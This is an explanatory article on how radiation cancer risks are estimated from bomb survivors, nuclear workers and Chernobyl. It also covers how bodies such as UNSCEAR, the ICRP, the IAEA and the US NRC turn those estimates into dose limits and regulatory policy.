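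In 2012, Kotaro Ozasa and colleagues published an analysis of deaths up to 2003 among the 86,611 survivors with estimated doses. Nearly four-fifths of them had received less than 100 mGy, and fewer than 6,000 had received 500 mGy or more. Of 10,929 deaths from solid cancer, the researchers attributed about one in twenty to radiation. For a person exposed at age 30, a dose of 1 Gy raised the rate of death from solid cancer at age 70 by 42 per cent. People exposed as children had a higher relative risk. The researchers also tested whether a dose threshold would fit the data better than a straight line, and their best estimate of the threshold was zero.

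In 2017, an analysis of new cancers rather than deaths complicated that result. Eric Grant and colleagues reported 22,538 solid cancers up to 2009 and linked 992 of them to radiation. The data for women fitted a straight line, but the data for men curved upwards, so for men a tenth of the dose carried only about a twentieth of the risk. No one has satisfactorily explained the difference. Among people who had received less than 100 mGy, the researchers still found a statistically significant rise in cancer with dose when they assumed a straight line for both sexes together.

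The study has limits besides the survivors' instant doses. The follow-up began five years after the bombings, so it missed people who had already died, and those who lived until 1950 may have been unusually robust. Rates of particular cancers in Japan also differ from those elsewhere, so applying the results to another country requires more assumptions.

### Nuclear workers and children's scans

INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, avoids the problem of relying on people who received their dose all at once, because its subjects wore badges that recorded small exposures over whole careers. In August 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported results in the medical journal BMJ for 309,932 workers, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to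 77 per cent.

Few workers received doses near 1 Gy. A career dose of 20 mGy would raise the death rate by about 1 per cent, adding roughly 0.2 percentage points to a 20 per cent lifetime risk. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, the same dose would add 0.1 points. The difference matters because the Committee had halved the bomb survivors' risk to allow for low doses. The workers' results give little support for halving it, although the uncertainty ranges for workers and survivors overlap.

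INWORKS had no individual smoking records for most workers. If workers with higher doses also smoked more, some of the apparent effect of radiation would come from tobacco. Leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly, so smoking probably doesn't explain most of the effect. Errors in the early badge readings are harder to rule out.

The US Million Person Study is meant to go further by covering about a million workers and veterans. Ian Fairlie, a consultant and long-standing critic of the nuclear industry, reports its early findings on about 600,000 people in nuclear-news' *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026). They include a risk of leukaemia, some evidence of an increase in solid cancers, a low risk of lung cancer and an association with Parkinson's disease. Fairlie argues that the findings contradict President Trump's position on radiation.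 His conclusion is premature because the study has not published an overall estimate of risk per unit of dose, and a list of associations cannot show whether risk rises with dose in a straight line or a gentler curve.

Medical scans provide evidence from people exposed when young. In September 2025 Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine on about 3.7 million children in the United States and Canada. Cancers of the blood and lymph system were more common in children whose bone marrow had received higher doses from scans. But doctors scan children who are ill, and some of those illnesses are early signs of a cancer or make one more likely. Excluding scans taken shortly before a diagnosis reduces this problem but does not remove it.

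### The same 500 deaths, twice

If a million people each receive 10 mSv, their collective dose is 10,000 person-sieverts. At a fatal cancer risk of 5 per cent per sievert, the projected number of deaths is 500. If a billion people each receive 0.01 mSv, the collective dose and the projected number of deaths are the same. That individual dose is slightly less than the 0.014 mSv that the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, gives for a chest X-ray.

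| | One million people, 10 mSv each | One billion people, 0.01 mSv each |
|---|---|---|
| Collective dose | 10,000 person-sieverts | 10,000 person-sieverts |
| Projected deaths | 500 | 500 |
| Added risk for each person | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Cancer deaths expected anyway | 200,000 | 200 million |
| Typical random variation in that total | 400 | 12,600 |

Critics object that "500 deaths" hides the difference between these cases. The evidence is reasonably good at 100 mSv. The estimate for 10 mSv extends the straight line down to a tenth of that dose, while the estimate for 0.01 mSv, about what a person receives from nature in one to two days, extends it to a ten-thousandth. A small departure from the straight line could reduce the 500 deaths to 50 or none. Multiplying by a billion people also makes a very uncertain risk look like a count of actual deaths.

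The same arithmetic applied to natural radiation gives 150,000 deaths for every year that a billion people receive 3 mSv. Newspapers don't report those deaths, but a projection of 500 from an accident can make headlines.

There is still a good argument for collective dose. If the straight line is correct, each tiny risk is real, and a billion of them add up to real deaths even though nobody can identify the victims. A rule that ignored small doses would also encourage dilution. The operator of a plant that exposed a million neighbours to 10 mSv each could spread the same collective dose over a billion people and claim to have eliminated the harm. Andrei Sakharov argued along similar lines about carbon-14 from bomb tests. The argument depends on the straight line holding at doses where nobody can test it, but a regulator who is unsure about the line still has a reason to be wary of dilution.

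### What supports the straight line

The linear no-threshold (LNT) model draws on the survivors and the workers, and on how radiation damages cells. X-rays and gamma rays harm DNA through electrons that pass through a cell as separate tracks. Once the dose is so low that most cells receive no track, lowering it further reduces the number of cells hit but not the damage to each, so the number of damaged cells falls in proportion to the dose. NRC staff argued in a 2012 paper that a threshold could exist only if repair was totally effective at low doses or if a single track could not produce an effect.

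Opponents reply that cancer takes more than DNA damage. Cells repair breaks in DNA, and badly damaged cells often die before they can multiply. The immune system may also destroy some early tumours. The NRC accepts that cells' response to low doses is complex and probably adaptive, and that the margin of error at those doses includes zero harm. But these defences would create a threshold only if they stopped every radiation-induced cancer below some dose. If they stopped nine out of ten, the dose-response line would be less steep, but some risk would remain.

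In 2005 the French Academies of Sciences and Medicine doubted that the straight line was valid at low doses, but the US National Academies endorsed it the following year in their BEIR VII report.

### The search for a threshold

The clearest case for a threshold comes from women who painted watch dials with radium in the early twentieth century and swallowed some when they shaped their brushes with their lips. Robert Rowland's study of 2,383 people exposed to radium found bone sarcomas, a rare cancer, in 64 of the 264 people whose bones had received more than 10 Gy and in none of the other 2,119. According to nuclear-news, the Million Person Study is re-examining the dial workers.

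This is impressive evidence about alpha particles and bone, but it may not apply to gamma rays or other organs. Bone sarcoma is so rare that a small increase in risk among 2,119 people might produce no cases.

People in parts of Kerala, in southern India, live on sand with high natural radioactivity. Raghu Nair and colleagues followed nearly 70,000 residents for an average of about ten years and reported in 2009 that cancer did not rise with dose. Their best estimate was a fall of 13 per cent per gray, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 58 per cent to a rise of 46 per cent. That range just includes the rise of 42 per cent per gray found among the bomb survivors, so the study doesn't rule out a cancer risk that increases in proportion to dose.

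A threshold for lifetime dose would have to allow for natural background radiation. At 3 mSv a year, the average person accumulates 210 mSv by the age of 70. If the threshold were 100 mSv over a lifetime, most people would cross it from background radiation alone, and any further dose would add to their risk. For most people to stay below a threshold, it would therefore have to depend on how fast the dose is received. That is plausible because repair takes time, but INWORKS is evidence against it because the workers it studied received their doses slowly.

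The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies that concluded any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. If so, a threshold would remove the 500 deaths projected for a billion people but might leave those projected for the million.

### The claim that low doses are beneficial

Some scientists go further and argue that small doses of radiation protect against cancer, an effect called hormesis. In 1984 Gregorio Olivieri, Judy Bodycote and Sheldon Wolff found that human blood cells exposed to a little radioactivity suffered less chromosome damage from a later large dose of X-rays than cells without that earlier exposure. Other laboratories have found similar adaptive responses, though not in every donor's cells. The protection tends to be temporary, and less chromosome damage in a dish does not establish that a person would be less likely to get cancer.

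The human evidence is much weaker. In 2004 researchers in Taiwan reported that about 10,000 people who had lived in apartments built with steel contaminated by cobalt-60 had a cancer death rate only about 3 per cent of the general public's. But the residents were younger than the general population, and the comparison did not properly account for age. A later study that did found a much smaller deficit in cancer overall and more leukaemia than expected in men.

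In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the LNT model, partly on the ground that low doses are beneficial, an idea known as hormesis. The petitioners asked to double the annual limit for workers from 50 to 100 mSv and to give the public the same limit. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021. It found no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for protection rules, and noted that no authoritative national or international advisory body supported using it as one.

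### The possibility that LNT is too optimistic

The straight line might instead underestimate the harm. Among INWORKS workers with cumulative doses below 100 mGy, the rate of death from solid cancer rose by about 112 per cent per gray, more than double the increase for the whole group. Laboratory experiments have also found damage in unirradiated cells near irradiated ones. If this bystander effect contributes to cancer, low doses could do more harm per gray than high ones.

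The slope for lower doses has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 45 to 180 per cent, which includes the 52 per cent for all workers. Small errors in dose or differences in smoking also matter more when the expected excess is small. Signals from damaged cells can kill neighbouring cells, which might protect against cancer. The evidence for a steeper risk is stronger than the evidence for hormesis in people, but it is not strong enough to replace the straight-line model.

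### What the Committee would attribute to radiation

In 2012 the Committee completed a report on which harms can be attributed to radiation and which can only be inferred. The Committee examined what an observer could know at different doses. It did not choose among the rival dose-response curves, much as its 1958 report had given leukaemia estimates with and without a threshold.

A doctor can attribute a person's acute injuries, such as radiation burns, to a high dose after ruling out other causes. The Committee did not think a doctor could do the same for an ordinary cancer, since no routine test can rule out its other possible causes. A doctor can still estimate the probability that radiation caused it. If 1 Gy raises the rate of a cancer by 42 per cent, then out of 142 cases among people with that dose, 42 would not otherwise have happened at that time. The probability for any one case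 is therefore about 30 per cent. At 100 mGy, it is about 4 per cent if the added risk is proportional to dose. Compensation schemes for nuclear workers in the United States and Britain use more elaborate versions of this calculation.

Researchers can attribute an increase in cancer in a population to radiation if the increase is large enough to distinguish from chance and they can exclude other explanations. The increase among the bomb survivors meets both conditions, so the Committee could accept that radiation had killed hundreds of people in the Life Span Study, even though it could not identify any of them individually.

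Hereditary effects did not meet the test because, although experiments had demonstrated them in animals, nobody had found an increase in humans that could be attributed to radiation. In 1958 the Committee had estimated that a dose of 10 mSv to a million people would cause at least 43 serious genetic effects. By 2012 it treated such harm as a risk that scientists could infer but had not observed in people.

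The Committee also concluded that researchers cannot reliably attribute increases in disease to chronic exposure at levels typical of natural background. It advised against estimating how many people would fall ill by multiplying very low doses by large populations when the added dose is at or below natural background. This advice clearly rules out the projection for a billion people. The projection for a million people at 10 mSv is borderline, because that dose is about three times the average annual background but natural doses are that high in some places.

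The Committee allowed an exception to the advice for health authorities, which may need projections to compare risks or decide where to spend money. They can use projections this way if they apply the method consistently, state the uncertainties and treat the projected deaths as "notional". So a regulator could use the figure of 500 to choose between two filters for a chimney, but should not announce that the chimney will kill 500 people.

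This distinction is sensible but a little hard to maintain in practice. A projection good enough to justify spending millions of dollars is bound to reach the public as a number of deaths. Governments with reactors also benefit from the advice, since it discourages the large totals their critics publish. Rival death tolls for Chernobyl differ partly for this reason. In 1958, when the small doses came from bombs, the Committee's own experts multiplied average doses by three billion people.

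The advice does not mean that small doses are harmless. An undetectable excess of deaths may be zero, or it may be thousands among millions of deaths from other causes. A government that cites the 2012 report as proof of safety misuses it as much as a campaigner who presents a projected death toll as a count of actual deaths.

### The American proposal of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump, who wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050, ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. According to the American Institute of Physics, his order described the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". He also told the NRC to consider fixed limits in place of the existing approach.

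The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule that largely upholds the science Trump had criticized. The agency found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no alternative model ready for regulators to use, so the rule would keep the linear model and the existing dose limits. But it would remove the principle that operators must keep even doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Under a "graded approach", operators would instead take specified precautions as doses rise past set levels.

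The NRC argues that the word "reasonably" no longer restrains operators, and that they now feel they must adopt any available way of reducing a dose, whatever it costs, because an inspector might otherwise penalize them. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, its chairman, Nieh, says the change raises the standard for clarity without lowering the standard for safety. KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* reports that the nuclear industry's trade association told reporters plants would not let doses rise to the limits. Plants have a financial reason to keep doses lower, since work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

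Opponents see a contradiction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC confirmed the science behind LNT while removing the safeguard based on it. According to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the organization, told Reuters that the rule would allow higher exposures to save the industry money. His concern is reasonable because, besides removing a phrase, the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses stayed within limits covering several years, and would let operators apply for higher public limits in particular cases.

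The two positions conflict less than critics suggest. A straight-line relationship between dose and risk implies that lower doses are safer, but it doesn't determine how much anyone should pay to lower them. The NRC already values avoiding one person-rem, or 0.01 person-sieverts, at $5,200 in its cost-benefit analyses. At a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, preventing one death means avoiding 2,000 person-rem, so the NRC's figure implies spending up to $10.4 million per death prevented. The NRC says that many operators use significantly higher benchmarks. It could have kept ALARA and told inspectors not to demand spending above $5,200 per person-rem, which would have addressed much of the complaint about an open-ended duty. The NRC replies that merely clarifying the principle would not have a lasting effect.

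The expected savings are also small for such a prominent change. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the whole industry would save about $9.5 million a year. It did not quantify every benefit, however, and a faster start for new reactor designs could be worth much more.

The rule was still a proposal in the latest schedules. Public comment closed on 31 August, according to ASNT, a society for industrial testing specialists, some of whom use radiation to inspect metal. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, listed the final rule for 31 December 2026, but by September it had moved the date to 17 February 2027. The NRC may still change the text. It dropped two disputed proposals from a rule on licensing hearings, issued under the same order, before publishing the final version on 3 November, according to The National Law Review's *Navigating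 Nuclear* (2026). The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### The industry's case for a cut-off

On 26 November 2026 the World Nuclear Association called on the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), governments and regulators to set a practical cut-off below which no further regulatory effort is needed. It also asked them to acknowledge the uncertainty at very low doses, so that decisions do not rest on the LNT model alone. As an example, it cited recyclable material that must go to waste facilities, at considerable cost, because it contains a trace of radioactivity.

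The association represents companies that would save money under such a cut-off, so its account of the evidence needs checking. It says there is clear evidence of harm only above about 100 mSv, whether people receive the dose at once or over a lifetime. INWORKS and the 2017 analysis of bomb survivors both found statistical links to harm below that level. Scientists can dispute whether this evidence is "clear", but people reading the association's description would hardly know it exists.

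A regulator can set a cut-off without assuming a biological threshold. It could accept that risk rises in a straight line with dose and still decide that a risk of one in two million is too small to justify an inspector's time. It would then need to consider how many people receive the dose and from how many sources, because a hundred exempt sources giving the same person 0.01 mSv each would add up to 1 mSv.

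## From risk estimate to dose limit: UNSCEAR, ICRP and IAEA

The World Nuclear Association sent its request to the ICRP, governments and regulators because UNSCEAR has no power to set a cut-off. An estimate of cancer risk passes through several bodies before it leads to a dose limit. The current international limit for workers, an average of 20 mSv a year, traces back to a 1988 UNSCEAR report.

### A higher estimate in 1988

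In 1977 UNSCEAR estimated that a dose of 1 Sv, received all at once, would cause fatal cancer in about 2.5 per cent of a population. Its *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation* (1988) raised the estimate to 4 to 5 per cent using one method of projecting future deaths and 7 to 11 per cent using another.

The American pathologist Arthur Upton, in *Risk Estimates for Carcinogenic Effects of Radiation*, explains why estimates of cancer risk rose in those years. Physicists had recalculated the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and concluded that neutrons, which do more damage than gamma rays for the same energy, had contributed very little. Researchers therefore attributed the same cancers to a smaller weighted dose. Ten more years of follow-up also raised the number of cancer deaths they attributed to the bombs, from 205 by 1975 to 340 by 1985.

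About 60 per cent of the survivors under study were still alive, so the risk estimate depended on how scientists projected future deaths. They could assume that radiation adds a roughly constant number of cancer deaths each year, or that the extra deaths increase with age in proportion to ordinary cancer. The newer data favoured the second assumption. According to ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991), the second assumption gives about twice as many deaths in total, but they come later in life, so each victim loses about 13 years instead of nearly 20.

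According to ATOMICA, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's online encyclopaedia, the Committee thought it reasonable to divide these figures by a factor between 2 and 10 to adjust them for low doses, but it did not choose a single value. Dividing the lowest estimate by 10 and the highest by 2 gives a range from 0.4 to 5.5 per cent per sievert. Anyone setting a dose limit would first have to narrow that range.

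### Where the judgement begins

In September 1987, before the Committee published its report, the ICRP approved a task group, chaired by Upton, to evaluate the new estimates. In 1990 the ICRP decided to divide the estimates by 2. It called this choice "somewhat arbitrary" and said it might overstate the risk. This gave a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert for the whole population and 4 per cent for workers, who include no children. The ICRP also said it wanted estimates that were unlikely to understate the harm, so its figure already included some caution before anyone had discussed a limit.

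The limit for workers had been 50 mSv a year since 1958. In 1977 the ICRP defended it by comparing deaths from radiation with accidental deaths in other industries. By 1990 the ICRP no longer found that comparison satisfactory, partly because safety standards vary between countries and there was little reason to think people expect the same safety in every job. Instead it worked out what would happen to people who received a given dose every year from age 18 to 65.

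| Dose every year (mSv) | Total over a working life (Sv) | Risk of death from the radiation | Average loss of life expectancy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.6% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 5.3% | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 8.6% | 1.1 |

The ICRP then looked for the dose whose consequences were just short of unacceptable, an approach it described as "inevitably subjective". It settled on a total of about 1 Sv over a working life. This became a limit of 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The calculations don't show that a 3.6 per cent risk of death is tolerable and a 5.3 per cent risk is not. Another group of experts could have accepted every number in the table and chosen a limit of 10 or 30 mSv a year.

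On the data available in 1977, a worker who received 50 mSv every year had a 2.9 per cent risk of dying from the radiation. To keep the risk at that level, the ICRP would have had to cut the limit to about 16 mSv. It instead accepted a slightly higher risk than the old limit had seemed to carry, although it said it had not used the 1977 figures to choose the new limit.

The ICRP's decision to divide by 2 mattered just as much. If it had divided by 5, which was also within the Committee's range, the risk at 50 mSv a year would have been roughly 3.4 per cent. That is slightly below the risk it accepted at 20 mSv, so it could have kept the old limit. The ICRP therefore had to settle a scientific question that the Committee had left open, although people often describe the Committee as handling the science and the ICRP as handling the values.

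### From recommendation to law

The IAEA published its International Basic Safety Standards in 1996 with five partners: the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the Pan American Health Organization and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The standards set the same dose limits for workers as the ICRP recommends. The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and bind states in projects that the IAEA assists. Other states can adopt, change or ignore them.

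The European Union issued Basic Safety Standards in the same year, as a directive that its members had to put into national law. Both these standards and the IAEA's adopted the ICRP's 1990 recommendations, according to Mobbs, Muirhead and Harrison (2010), in *Risks from Ionising Radiation*, a report from Britain's Health Protection Agency (HPA). The directive, not the IAEA's standards, obliged Britain to change its law, which it did through the Ionising Radiations Regulations 1999. These set annual limits of 20 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. They were a little stricter than the ICRP had asked, because they applied the 20 mSv limit to each calendar year and let an employer average a worker's dose over five years only after showing that the annual limit was impracticable.

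| Body | Legal standing | Who sits on it | Main source of money | Contribution to the worker limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Committee of the UN General Assembly | Scientists chosen by member states | UN budget | A risk of 4 to 11% per sievert at high doses, to be divided by 2 to 10 |
| ICRP | Charity registered in Britain | Experts chosen by the ICRP | Voluntary grants and sales of publications | A risk of 4% per sievert for workers, and a limit averaging 20 mSv a year |
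| IAEA | Organization of states with its own treaty | Governments | Payments from member states | An international standard with the same limit |

### Why states left the limits to others

The ICRP began giving advice on radiation protection nearly three decades before UNSCEAR was created. A congress of radiologists founded it in 1928, under another name, to protect people who worked with X-rays and radium. At its 1934 meeting in Zurich, the Swiss hosts insisted on four of the eleven places, and the German authorities replaced a Jewish member with someone they preferred. The ICRP then adopted rules that gave it full control over its membership. The founders of UNSCEAR instead let governments choose its members, because they wanted governments to stand behind the findings.

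Meeting a limit also costs some countries more than others. A state with old reactors or deep uranium mines may have to spend far more than its neighbour to get doses below 20 mSv. The ICRP says it does not intend to write a regulatory text, because conditions vary and each country has its own laws and practices. In the 1950s the bomb tests gave governments another reason not to let UNSCEAR set limits. If it had set one for the public, its delegates would have had to say whether fallout exceeded that limit.

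Supporters of the division say that rival states can accept an estimate without accepting a rule. The United States is a good example, though it was not in dispute with the ICRP. Its delegates sat on the Committee that raised the risk estimate in 1988. *Cut Radiation Exposure 60%, Panel to Urge* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports that a US National Academy of Sciences panel then found radiation to be three to four times as deadly as scientists had believed. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still allows workers 50 mSv a year. If accepting the estimate had meant accepting the 20 mSv limit, American officials would have had a reason to contest it.

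The ICRP also included scientists from rival states. Among the members who adopted its 1990 recommendations were Angelina Guskova from Moscow, who had treated workers at the Mayak plant, and scientists from China, Poland and the United States. They served as individuals, so their agreement committed no government, which made it easier for them to recommend a numerical dose limit.

The division also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the limit. A worker who thinks 20 mSv is too high can complain to the national regulator, which can point to the IAEA's standards. The IAEA can point to the ICRP. The ICRP only gives advice, and it cites the science of the Committee, which does not set limits.

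### Dan Beninson's several posts

The separation between estimating risk and recommending dose limits looks weaker given that one person held senior posts in both. Dan Beninson, an Argentine radiation expert, joined his country's atomic energy commission in 1955, ran UNSCEAR's secretariat from 1974 to 1979, when the 1977 report came out, and chaired the ICRP from 1985 to 1993. Argentina's commission was both developing and regulating nuclear power at the time. From 1987 to 1989, while chairing the ICRP, Beninson was also on the board of INVAP, an Argentine reactor builder that had to meet the dose limits the ICRP recommended.

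Beninson does not appear to have been protecting the industry in 1990. That June, he told reporters that radiation was about three times as risky as the ICRP had thought in 1977. "Any dose of radiation, no matter how small, means a risk," the Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying. Under his chairmanship, the ICRP cut the worker limit by 60 per cent. A more cautious chairman might have pressed for 10 mSv, and the published record does not show whether Beninson's other posts influenced the choice of 20 mSv. A rule against holding such posts together would have prevented that question from arising.

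Beninson had left the Committee's secretariat long before the 1988 report. Giovanni Silini's roles overlapped more directly. He headed the secretariat for most of the 1980s and was also a member of the ICRP from 1985, so he helped to prepare the Committee's estimate and then to decide how the ICRP should use it. Lars-Erik Holm, a Swedish scientist, later chaired the Committee and then the ICRP. Such overlap has existed since the Committee began. Rolf Sievert was chairing the ICRP when he defended the Committee's 1958 report before the General Assembly.

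### The charge of circular endorsement

Critics object that these bodies cite one another as if their findings were independent. Arthur Upton chaired both the National Academy of Sciences panel that seemed to confirm the higher risk in 1990 and the ICRP's task group on risk, whose job included evaluating the panel's estimates. By 1994 the Committee was using a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, the same value the ICRP had adopted four years earlier. The Committee had its own calculations to support that value, but the two bodies used the same data and some of the same experts, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

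Britain had a similar arrangement. The HPA advised the government on whether to follow the ICRP's recommendations, and Mobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the ICRP draws members from organizations such as the HPA. Roger Clarke and, before him, John Dunster directed the HPA's predecessor, and both were among the people who adopted the 1990 recommendations. Mobbs and colleagues write that professionals throughout the world recognize the ICRP's system as valid, but some of those professionals designed it.

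The usual reply is that there are few experts. Judging a risk estimate requires understanding how physicists reconstruct doses and how epidemiologists count cancers, and governments with nuclear programmes employ many of the people who can do this. If the ICRP excluded everyone who had worked for the Committee or a nuclear agency, it would lose much of the knowledge it needs. The bodies also sharply raised their risk estimates when new data came in, which is hard to explain if their main purpose was to protect one another or the industry.

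In UNSCEAR (2000), the Committee said it had tried to remain independent and neutral, and it thanked representatives of WHO, the IAEA and the ICRP for contributing to its discussions. Such contact is useful because the people who will use an estimate can ask about its weak points. It would compromise independence less if the Committee published the other positions its experts hold, and if nobody evaluated an estimate for one body after helping to produce it for another.

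The best-known outside challenge came from the European Committee on Radiation Risk (ECRR), a private group despite its official-sounding name. It argued that the ICRP greatly underestimates the danger from some radioactive materials inside the body. The HPA's predecessor called the ECRR's method arbitrary, and a French government institute found it poorly founded. Both organizations belonged to the profession the ECRR was criticizing, but the ECRR's evidence was still inadequate.

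A more informative British government inquiry, which included some of the critics, reported in 2004 that the evidence did not support their much higher risk estimates. But it also had considerable reservations about the official method of applying the bomb survivors' risks to people who absorb small amounts of radioactive material over many years. The HPA included that warning in its own report six years later.

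### The 1959 agreement between WHO and the IAEA

The IAEA's relationship with WHO has drawn a similar complaint. In the 1950s and 1960s, several UN organizations competed, often fiercely, for a role in radiation protection. Lindee and colleagues argue that the IAEA gained disproportionate power because it was the only one of them with statutory duties in both radiation protection and nuclear safety. In May 1959, during this rivalry, the World Health Assembly approved an agreement between WHO and the IAEA.

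Under the agreement, WHO recognizes that the IAEA has the main responsibility for promoting and coordinating research on atomic energy and its peaceful uses, but WHO keeps its right to do all kinds of international health work, including research. If either organization plans a programme on a subject in which the other may have a substantial interest, it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". The agreement also allows both to protect confidential information.

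Critics think the words "mutual agreement" let the IAEA block research into the harms of nuclear power, which the agency promotes. Starting in 2007, a campaign called IndependentWHO held a vigil outside WHO's Geneva headquarters for about ten years to demand a revision of the agreement. WHO replies that the IAEA has no veto, that the duty to consult applies equally to both sides, and that UN agencies often make similar agreements.

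The text mostly supports WHO. It requires the two organizations to seek agreement but does not forbid either from going ahead without it. The critics' worry is more plausible as a description of how officials behave than of what the text requires. Officials who must consult a richer and more specialized agency may drop a project to avoid a quarrel, and a dropped project leaves little evidence for historians.

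WHO has been stricter than the IAEA on at least one subject, radon in homes. In 2009 it advised countries to aim for no more than 100 becquerels per cubic metre of air (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and to go no higher than 300 where 100 was impossible. The IAEA's later standards allow governments to choose any level up to 300. But radon seeps into houses from the ground, so a strict limit on it does not threaten the nuclear industry. A study of a reactor accident would be a harder test of WHO's independence.

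## Chernobyl: counting observed and projected harm

On 26 April 1986 a power surge during an engineering test destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Radioactive material escaped for about ten days. The heaviest fallout landed in Belarus, Ukraine and western Russia, all then part of the Soviet Union, and lighter fallout reached most of Europe. The accident released about 9 per cent as much caesium-137 as all atmospheric bomb tests combined.

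UNSCEAR assessed Chernobyl's consequences in 1988, 2000, 2008 and 2018, concentrating on illnesses that doctors had observed. Many people wanted a death toll that included future deaths, but the Committee has refused to give one. A group of UN bodies and governments estimated about 4,000 deaths, a study by two of their critics estimated 30,000 to 60,000, and some claims run to hundreds of thousands.

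### The 1988 report and the emergency workers

In 1988 the Committee estimated average doses across the northern hemisphere and reviewed what had happened to the people at the plant. The clinical evidence came from the Soviet doctors who treated them. *Acute radiation effects in victims of the Chernobyl accident* (Guskova, Barabanova and colleagues, 1988), an appendix to the Committee's report, presented this evidence.

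Doctors at first suspected acute radiation sickness in 237 people. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* (2002) gives the outcomes by dose.

| Estimated dose (Gy) | Patients | Deaths in the first months |
|---|---|---|
| 6–16 | 21 | 20 |
| 4–6 | 21 | 7 |
| 2–4 | 55 | 1 |
| Less than 2 | 140 | 0 |

Doctors eventually confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 of the 237 suspected cases. Nobody outside the plant and its emergency crews developed it. Few other causes produce this illness, and deaths rose steeply with dose, so there is almost no doubt that radiation killed the 28 patients. Total death tolls vary slightly because the Committee now adds two workers who died at once from other injuries, making 30, while the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency adds three deaths, making 31.

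### Childhood cancers that appeared too early

The main danger to the public in the first weeks was iodine-131 in fresh milk. Soviet authorities were slow to warn farmers, especially those with a few cows of their own, and many children received high doses to the thyroid.

Specialists expected only a small, delayed rise in thyroid cancer. By one estimate, cases in children might increase by about 5 per cent over thirty years. Many experts thought the disease took at least ten years to appear, and that radioactive iodine inside the body was less likely to cause it than radiation from outside. But doctors in Belarus diagnosed five children with thyroid cancer in 1989, 31 in 1990 and 62 in 1991.

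International experts were in the country at the time because the Soviet government had asked in October 1989 for an outside assessment. The IAEA organized the International Chernobyl Project in response. Its medical teams examined 1,356 people in seven contaminated and six comparison settlements. They found no illness they could attribute to radiation, but thought a detectable rise in thyroid tumours was possible later.

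The historian Kate Brown gives a damaging account of this project in *The Big Secret in the Academy Is That Most Research Is Secret*, published by the American Association of University Professors. She writes that Soviet doctors, who were seeing 20 to 30 times the usual number of thyroid cancers in children, gave the visitors biopsies from these patients. The visitors doubted the diagnoses because the doses seemed too low and the cancers too early. At a meeting in 1991, Fred Mettler, the American who led the health group, said he had taken the biopsies to his laboratory and they had "checked out". Yet the project's final report mentioned only "rumors" of such cancers.

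Some Western scientists suggested in 1992 that doctors were finding more cancers because they were examining more children. This was reasonable, since an ultrasound scan can reveal small tumours that would never have caused symptoms. But ultrasound screening alone had found only 12 per cent of the childhood cases in Belarus, and many of the children had tumours that had already spread, usually to the lungs.

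Children born later provided even better evidence. Iodine-131 decays within months, so a child born in 1988 received none. Among Belarusian girls under ten, the annual rate of thyroid cancer was about 4 per million in 1986–1990, 33 in 1991–1995 and 3 in 1996–2000, when nearly all girls of that age had been born after the accident. More thorough examination would not explain why the rate fell again.

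UNSCEAR did not run the International Chernobyl Project, but it published no further assessment of the accident until 2000. A European Commission panel had confirmed the increase in thyroid cancer in Belarus by 1993. The Committee later wrote that forecasters in 1987 had expected a "considerable increase" in thyroid cancer, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 5 per cent.

### The records in Soviet clinics

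Brown also argues that international experts neglected a large body of Soviet medical evidence. In the summer after the accident, doctors in Ukraine examined 70,000 children and more than 100,000 adults. Over the next five years, doctors in Ukraine and Belarus reported in classified documents that five major categories of disease were becoming more common each year. In April 1989, the Belarusian scientist Evgenii Konoplia reported more birth defects, more heart disease in adults and more anaemia in children.

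Moscow kept Chernobyl health data secret until June 1989. Brown reports that the KGB still withheld doctors' measurements of radioactivity in patients after that, and that someone stole four computers containing the data. The visiting experts instead estimated doses from environmental contamination and from what people said they had eaten.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that the Soviet data were incomplete and that critics thought the project's sample too small. The project's own report, published by the IAEA, cites limits on time, staff and money. Konoplia's colleagues also found similar levels of radioactivity in bodies from cleaner and more contaminated provinces, probably because contaminated food had reached the cleaner ones. If people in the project's comparison settlements were eating the same food, the project was comparing two exposed groups and could have missed an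 effect.

But a rise in recorded illness does not show that radiation caused it. Doctors were examining far more people than before, and Konoplia accepted that this might explain some of the increase. But he said the rates had kept rising for three years, even though hospitals in the contaminated regions had lost half their staff. Stress, poverty and worse medical care could also produce a steady rise. The records would be much more informative if researchers could match each patient's illness to a measured dose.

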